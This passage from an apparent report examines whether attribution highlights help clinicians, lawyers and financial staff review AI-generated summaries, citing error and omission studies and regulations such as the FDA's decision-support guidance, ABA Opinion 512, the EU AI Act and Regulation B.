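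The system also flagged too many sentences to guide a clinician through a long record. To meet its target for missed omissions, it flagged an average of 71 of 115 source sentences in one collection of hospital records and 236 of 359 in another, roughly two thirds in each case.

Lawyers describe a similar split between checking what an answer contains and looking for what it lacks. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) quotes interviews with four lawyers about how they review another lawyer's work. One reads the cited passages to check the facts, then looks through the rest of the contract for anything the answer missed. Another first identifies the key elements, such as five exceptions to a rule, and checks that all five are there. A highlight can speed up the first lawyer's reading of cited passages, but it doesn't help with the search through the rest of the contract and may discourage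 it.

Financial analysts need more precise links to the source. In *FinGround* (2026), 24 analysts spent four weeks using a system that checks statements about company filings. They strongly preferred references to a particular table cell over references to a paragraph, because they could check a figure in seconds rather than minutes. They most valued being told explicitly when the source and the answer conflicted, for example when the two gave different figures. Of the 27 errors that the system missed and the analysts reported, 56% involved calculated figures. Highlights are of limited use for these. If a summary gives profit growth as 12% when profit rose from $4.0 billion to $4.4 billion, a highlight may correctly mark both amounts, but the analyst still has to calculate that the growth was 10%.

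The layout of the sources also matters. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) compared two displays that both had citations and access to the sources. One was an ordinary linear display, and the other arranged the sources in space and labelled evidence as supporting, contradicting or insufficient. Users of the spatial display checked summaries faster and more accurately, one of the few results in which both improved together. The spatial display also led users to judge the evidence rather than just locate it.

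### Navigation or reassurance

The evidence supports using highlights to find passages. Editors at Thomson Reuters used them to reach relevant text and to correct a wrong summary. Clinicians like going straight from a statement to its source, and analysts save time when a link leads to the exact figure. Long records are hard to search by hand, so finding the right passage quickly leaves reviewers more time to read it.

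The evidence for better error detection is much weaker, and the students in the *HoT* experiment got worse at rejecting wrong answers. That experiment did not involve summaries or professionals, so the effect may differ in size here. But the editor's remark about light blue shows that a professional can take the same unjustified comfort from colour. The danger is greatest for uncoloured text, because a reader who trusts the highlight has no reason to look there. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes a discharge summary that listed a patient's drugs without the reasons for them. A reviewer could fix it only by noticing the omission and going back to the records.

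Readers can therefore reasonably use a highlight to decide where to start reading, but not where to stop. A display can make this clearer by explaining its colours, beginning with what the software scored. "Important text" is too vague. With a label such as "Effect of masking each line on the sentence you selected" or "average attention over the whole summary", a reader would know whether the colours concern one statement or all of them. The scale should also mean the same thing in every document. For attention, a display could divide each score by the score every word would get if attention were even. In the evenly attended court case, the values would then run from 0.96 to 1.06, and the whole text would have nearly the same pale colour. A word with an attention score of 0.02 would get 96.

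Unread text needs an appearance of its own, such as grey stripes, and the page index should show it too. For the hospital record, with scores from masking one line at a time, the key might read:

| Appearance | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Dark | Without this line, the model would be much less likely to write the selected sentence |
| Pale | Without this line, the model would be slightly less likely to write it |
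| White | The model read this line, but removing it alone made almost no difference. Another line may state the same fact, or the line may matter for something the summary omits |
| Grey stripes | The model did not read this line |

With these scores, both allergy entries would be white when the clinician selects "Allergic to penicillin". The kidney test would also be white, but for a different reason. The clinician can at least see from the key that white covers both situations.

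None of these studies tested whether readers take such a key into account. To find out, a hospital could insert known errors and omissions into a set of summaries, including some whose evidence lies in white or unread text, and have clinicians review them with and without highlighting. The number of errors that remain after editing would be a better measure than the time saved or the clinicians' trust.

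## What medicine, law and finance require of an explained summary

The rules on explanation and review in medicine, law and finance rarely mention summaries. Whether a rule applies usually depends on how people use the summary.

A summary informs a person if the reader can open the source and then makes up their own mind. It feeds a decision if another program acts on it, or if the person who signs the decision simply adopts it. The next doctor who reads the summary of the four-line hospital record can still find the kidney test in the record. But if an insurer's software receives only the summary and uses it to approve or refuse follow-up care, it has no access to the test.

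A human signature does not show whether a decision was automated. In case C-634/21 (2023), about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender who received it "draws strongly" on it. The court was ruling on a number, so applying its reasoning to text is an extrapolation. But a bank arguably draws just as strongly on generated summaries if its staff refuse every applicant whose summary mentions missed payments.

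### Errors in medical summaries

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 450 notes that a language model had written from consultation transcripts. The clinicians found unsupported content in 191 of the notes' 12,999 sentences (1.47%) and classed 84 of these as major, meaning that the error could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Of the 49,590 transcript sentences, 1,712 (3.45%) belonged in the notes but were left out, and the clinicians classed 286 of these omissions as major. That is about one major unsupported sentence for every five notes and two major omissions for every three. Highlights can't help with the omissions, which outnumber the unsupported sentences.

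Doctors also make mistakes in summaries. In *Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), Williams and colleagues had physicians review summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a physician or a language model had written them. The reviewers found an average of 2.91 errors in each model-generated summary and 1.82 in each physician's summary. They judged a typical error about equally harmful in both.

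These rates depend heavily on the model and on how strict the check is. *From Attribution to Abstention* counted a sentence as faulty if any part of it lacked support. By that measure, 38% of one small medical model's sentences were faulty, about 26 times the rate that Asgari and colleagues found. A hospital therefore has to test its own summarizer on its own records instead of relying on a published rate.

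### Independent review of a software recommendation

US law treats software that helps to diagnose or treat patients as a medical device unless it meets four criteria, which Congress added in 2016. Software that meets all of them needs no review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency explains how it interprets the criteria in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The latest version dates from 29 January 2026 and makes a small correction to one issued on 6 January. It is guidance and doesn't bind anyone. In short, the software must:

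1. not analyze medical images, or signals such as heart tracings
2. display, analyze or print medical information
3. support a clinician's judgement without replacing it
4. let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on them

The FDA lists patient reports and summaries, such as discharge papers, among the functions that can meet criterion 3. Software that only displays or prints a record isn't decision support, but an abstractive summarizer also selects facts and rewords them.

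In one of the agency's examples, software close to a summarizer takes a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary with a specific diagnosis, which a clinician then revises and finalizes. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for this software if only one diagnosis is clinically appropriate. If the software analyzed the scan itself, it would be a device that the agency intends to regulate. The medical model in *From Attribution to Abstention* accepted images as well as text, so a US hospital that used it this way would probably be using a device.

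Criterion 4 concerns explanation. The FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose and users, its inputs, how they built and validated the algorithm, and what is known or unknown about the particular patient, including missing or corrupted data. It allows other approaches if they also enable independent review.

An example that fails criterion 4 shows how far an attribution would go. The software reads a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases, and the use is not urgent. The FDA still considers it a device, for three reasons:

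| What the clinician can't find out | Would an attribution supply it? |
|---|---|
| Which information from the record or the radiologist's report the software considers | Partly. It shows which text affected the result, but a score near zero can also belong to text that the software read |
| Whether the developers kept training and validation data separate, and which patients the data covered | No |
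| Which key variables influenced the recommendations | Yes, if it is faithful |

In this guidance, the agency comes closest to asking for an attribution in the last row, but it doesn't say how a developer should show that the listed variables were the influential ones. It mentions usability testing, which an unfaithful highlight could pass.

When a summary only restates the record, the record is the basis that a doctor needs to review. A link from "Allergic to penicillin" to lines A and B lets the doctor judge the statement, whether or not those lines caused the summarizer to write it. A source link therefore seems to serve criterion 4 better than an attribution does, provided that the doctor can also see the surrounding text.

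If the summarizer adds advice such as "avoid amoxicillin", an attribution might correctly highlight both allergy entries, but the advice also depends on the fact that amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin, which is not in the record. The FDA expects software to identify the guideline or other source behind a recommendation and to show how the patient's data match it. An attribution cannot identify a guideline that is not in the record, because it only divides credit among the record's lines.

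The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails criterion 4, whatever kind of explanation it gives, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The same allergy summary might therefore pass on an ordinary ward but fail if its maker intends it for emergency teams who must choose an antibiotic at once. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency moved this limit from criterion 3 to criterion 4 in 2026 but still did not define when a decision is time-critical.

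The guidance also indirectly covers omissions. It describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, as a cause of both following bad advice and failing to act because nothing prompted the user. A doctor makes the second mistake if they never order the kidney test because the summary doesn't mention it.

### The end of federal model cards

Separate US rules cover the software in which hospitals keep their records. Since January 2025, certified record systems that offer predictive tools have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each tool, a set often called a model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists attributes such as the developer, funding source, intended use, out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data.

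Whether a summarizer counts as a predictive tool is debatable. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the definition, which covers models that learn from training data and support decisions with a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis". A summary stating that a patient's heart failure is getting worse contains an evaluation, but one that only condenses the notes might fall outside the definition.

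Even for a summarizer covered by the requirement, an attribution would have been neither necessary nor sufficient to meet it. Unlike a model card, which describes the tool and is the same for every patient, an attribution describes one output for one patient and does not show who paid for the tool or how well it performs.

The requirement is about to end. In October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification program, finalized a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), the rule abolishes the model cards for predictive tools, along with developers' duties to keep them up to date and to manage the tools' risks. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report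 to Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) accepts that few clinicians read the cards but argues that the main readers were hospital committees, which used them to decide whether to buy a tool and could later compare its performance with what the vendor had promised. A large majority of the public comments opposed the change.

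From the end of December, a hospital that wants this information will have to ask for it in its purchase contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. For a summarizer with highlights, the contract could also cover error and omission rates on the hospital's own types of record, the longest source the model processes in full, and the target score and baseline used to compute the highlights. Vendors that want to stay outside device regulation still have a reason to publish some of the old information voluntarily, because the FDA recommends describing training data and validation results under criterion 4.

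### What lawyers must check

Generated legal summaries can score higher than lawyers' own and still fall well short of full marks. The *Vals Legal AI Report* (2025) compared commercial tools with lawyers on the same tasks. For summarizing documents, the best tool scored 77.2% and the lawyers scored 50.3%. The scores combine errors and omissions, so they don't show how many of the lost points came from false statements.

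The evidence on false statements is clearer for tools that answer legal questions with citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) found in *Hallucination-Free?* that products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of test questions. Some answers cited a real case that did not support the claim. The tests date from 2024, so current products may do better.

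The American Bar Association addressed generative AI tools in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own professional rules. It treats checking a tool's output as part of a lawyer's duty of competence, with the amount of checking depending on the tool and the task. Before submitting generated work to a court, a lawyer must review it and correct any misstatements of law or fact and any failure to include controlling legal authority.

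An attribution can't fulfill this duty because it doesn't show whether a statement is true. The opinion does not require an explanation of how the model reached its output, and a lawyer who had read the whole contract would not need highlighted passages.

The ABA does allow a shortcut for large jobs. A lawyer who uses a tool to summarize many long contracts need not read them all if the lawyer has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate. How much this establishes depends on the size of the sample. If 60 randomly chosen summaries contain no errors, the true share of faulty summaries could still be as high as about 5%, at the usual 95% level of confidence:

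highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / number of summaries checked = 3/60 = 5%

Among 1,000 contracts, that would be 50 faulty summaries. Checking 300 would lower the limit to about 1%. The lawyer has to compare each sampled summary with the whole contract. Reading only the highlighted clauses would be faster, but the lawyer would miss clauses that the summary left out and so underestimate the error rate.

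Confidentiality also affects the choice of attribution method. The opinion requires a lawyer to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from what its users type. If a firm uses a masking method with an outside provider, it could have to send a confidential contract hundreds of times to explain a single summary. Running an open model on the firm's own computers avoids this.

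### Summaries for judges under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest ordinary duties on systems it classes as high-risk. An annex lists these systems, including those that help courts, or others acting on their behalf, research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to those facts. The list probably covers a program that condenses the evidence in a 300-page case file for a judge, since the judge uses it to establish the facts, but it does not cover a law firm's own summarizer.

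Article 6(3) makes an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. A system can qualify by performing only a preparatory task for an assessment. The recitals, which explain the act's purpose, give examples such as indexing, searching, processing text and translating documents, but don't mention summaries.

Unlike an index, which helps a judge find things in the file, a summary selects facts, and the judge may read it instead of the file. If a witness withdrew a statement on page 210 and the summary includes only the original statement, the judge may decide the case based on the withdrawn statement. The exception is therefore easier to justify for a three-line description that helps a clerk send the file to the right department than for a summary of the evidence.

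Adding highlights would not by itself make the evidence summary a preparatory tool. Records that judges regularly opened the sources and departed from the summary would be more relevant, because they help show whether the summary influences outcomes. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people by using their personal data to evaluate, for example, their behaviour, health or finances. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market.

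Three articles deal with explanation:

| Article | What it requires for a high-risk system | Would a sentence attribution be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | Users (the court, in this case) can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Instructions state accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, how the system can help to explain its output | No. It could be one of the explanatory features, but the instructions also have to cover accuracy and risks |
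| 14, human oversight | The people in charge understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and can override it | No. It could be one of the interpretation tools the article mentions |
| 86, right to explanation | A person whom a decision seriously affects can get a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | No. It describes how the summary came about, but not what part the summary played or why the judge decided as they did |

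Article 14 could even be a reason not to use highlights. In the experiment with students, highlights made them more likely to accept wrong answers, which is the bias that overseers are meant to resist under Article 14. A court that relied on highlights for oversight would need evidence that its own staff catch more errors with them.

An explanation under Article 86 might read: "The court used a generated summary to find the relevant witness statements. The judge read statements 3 and 7 in full and found the second witness more credible because a receipt confirmed the date." Nobody could derive these sentences from attention weights or Shapley values.

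Courts have more time to prepare for the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July. The National Law Review reported that month, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that the amendment postpones the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including courts and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties but depends on the same classification, so it probably has little practical effect before those duties start.

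### Reasons for refusing credit

Comparable error counts for financial summaries are scarce. The errors that analysts reported in *FinGround* show which kinds get through but not how often, because the paper doesn't give the number of statements they checked.

A loan officer may read a summary of a loan file before opening the file, or a scoring model may take the summary as input. In both cases, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Citing an internal policy or a low score is not enough. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

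This rule requires the explanation to be faithful, which few rules in these three fields do. A lender would violate it by giving a plausible reason that played no part in the refusal. Attribution methods are therefore more relevant in lending than in a hospital, and lenders use Shapley values to find the main factors behind a credit score.

The result depends on the baseline, however. Take an invented scoring formula:

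score = 600 − 20 × (missed payments) + (income in thousands of dollars)

The pass mark is 650. An applicant with two missed payments and an income of $40,000 scores 600 and is 50 points short. The commentary mentions two ways to select the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants. Suppose that both groups average 650 points but differ in their make-up:

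| Baseline | Average missed payments | Average income | Points lost through missed payments | Points lost through income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who just passed | 0 | $50,000 | 40 | 10 |
| All applicants | 1 | $70,000 | 20 | 30 |

The main reason is missed payments under one baseline and low income under the other. Shapley values and integrated gradients both give exactly these numbers because the formula only adds up separate terms. Each answer is correct for its baseline, and the commentary allows either.

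A generated summary adds a step before the scoring model. Suppose the applicant's file contains "Missed two payments in 2024 while in hospital; both since repaid", and the summary contains only "Missed two payments in 2024". An attribution for the scoring model would correctly identify missed payments as a reason, and an attribution for the summary would correctly highlight the sentence in the file. Neither would show that the summary omitted the repayment. The applicant might well notice and object after reading the reason in the letter. A plain sentence about late payments would be more useful to the applicant than a list of highlighted words such as "missed", "two" and "2024".

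### The EU ruling on automated decisions

European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit check rated the customer's finances as too weak.

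The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The court suggested that explaining how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result could be enough. A company can't refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

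Like the complex formula that the court rejected, a table of attribution scores is hard for a layperson to interpret and does not show what would have changed the result. In the lending example, the applicant would have scored 640 with no missed payments, which is still below 650. But an applicant told that missed payments account for 40 of the 50 missing points might conclude that a clean record would have been enough. For more complex models, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot in general show how the output would respond to a change.

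Running the system again on changed data answers the question directly. For the summarized loan file, the lender could add the repayment to the summary and calculate a new score. If the application then passes, the lender can give a short explanation: "The system did not take into account that you had repaid both missed payments. If it had, it would have approved your application." This test requires access to every step from file to decision, but not to attention weights or gradients.

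The right applies to decisions made solely by automated means, so it does not cover a decision that a loan officer makes after reading both the file and the summary. It may cover decisions by an officer who always follows the summary, if courts extend the reasoning of the SCHUFA case to text.

### Model risk in banks

Bank supervisors care less about single decisions than about whether a bank understands and controls its models. In the United States, the main guidance for 15 years was a 2011 letter from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (SR 11-7). Under it, banks should test whether a model's design is sound, monitor its performance, compare its predictions with real outcomes and have independent experts challenge it. The letter defines a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A summary is not a quantitative estimate, so a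 summarizer that only informs an analyst fits the definition badly. If a credit model turns the summary into a score, the summarizer becomes part of a system that does fit.

The agencies replaced the letter in April 2026 with revised guidance that excludes generative AI. A US bank therefore has no model risk guidance written for its summarizers, but its general duties still require it to manage their risks. The older tests remain useful. Comparing predictions with outcomes would mean checking summaries against their sources and counting errors and omissions, as lawyers must do to use the ABA's shortcut.

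*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) is a paper on explainability from the Financial Stability Institute, a body at the Bank for International Settlements that advises supervisors. It notes that most existing guidance for banks does not mention explainability, although rules on documentation and validation imply it. It discusses SHAP and similar methods and warns that their explanations can be inaccurate or unstable. It suggests that supervisors could accept complex models that are hard to explain if they perform better and the bank adds safeguards, such as closer monitoring and human oversight. By this reasoning, a bank that has tested its summarizer well but has no attributions may be in a better position than one that shows attractive highlights but has not counted the summarizer's errors.

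In *Explainable AI for Automatic Document Classification in Regulated Finance*, Stenhammar and Alavala (2026) worked with Norion Bank on a transformer that labels internal reports as public, internal, confidential or strictly confidential. They used attention weights and integrated gradients to show which words had influenced each label, hoping to support trust and audits. They examined whether those words were meaningful signs of sensitivity, which is again a matter of plausibility.

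The training and test documents were artificial and came from the same templates, so Stenhammar and Alavala caution that the results may not carry over to real financial documents. They present European rules on automated decisions as a reason to explain the labels, but those rules protect people, and marking a report "confidential" rarely decides anything about a person. An auditor would probably want the bank's classification policy, the rate of wrong labels and a record of who changed which label. The highlights could then help explain individual mistakes.

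### Reasons, evidence and records

These rules mostly require reasons, evidence that someone can review, and records. Attributions report influence, which overlaps with each of these but is not the same as any of them:

| Requirement | What would meet it | What an attribution can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons (Regulation B, C-203/22, Article 86) | A plain statement of the factors behind a decision and, in some cases, of what would have changed it | Candidate factors, which someone still has to test and put into words |
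| Reviewable evidence (FDA criterion 4, ABA Opinion 512, Article 14) | Source passages in context, with a warning about missing or unread text | A place to start reading |
| Records (hospital contracts, bank validation, the AI Act's logging duties) | The source, summary, model version, reviewer's changes and error counts | An entry in the record, useful only with its target score, baseline and settings |

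Records of human review can show how often clinicians disagree with an AI, which no attribution would show. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). A highlight on each request might have made the AI's choices look well founded. The public learned of the disagreement only because the agency had kept records and a lawsuit forced their release.

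A similar record for summaries would store what the reviewer added, removed and corrected. A hospital could then see, for example, that reviewers restored an omitted follow-up test in one summary out of ten. Keeping the attribution scores too may help explain such a pattern, but only while the model is available. If a provider withdraws a closed model, nobody can recalculate the scores or check them with another method.

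Two of these rules give direct legal weight to what influenced a model's output: the FDA's example about key variables, and the requirement that a lender's reasons describe the factors it actually considered. The faithfulness of an explanation is therefore a legal concern as well as a technical one. If an unfaithful attribution leads a lender to cite low income when the model relied on missed payments, the letter to the applicant is false, even if it sounds reasonable.
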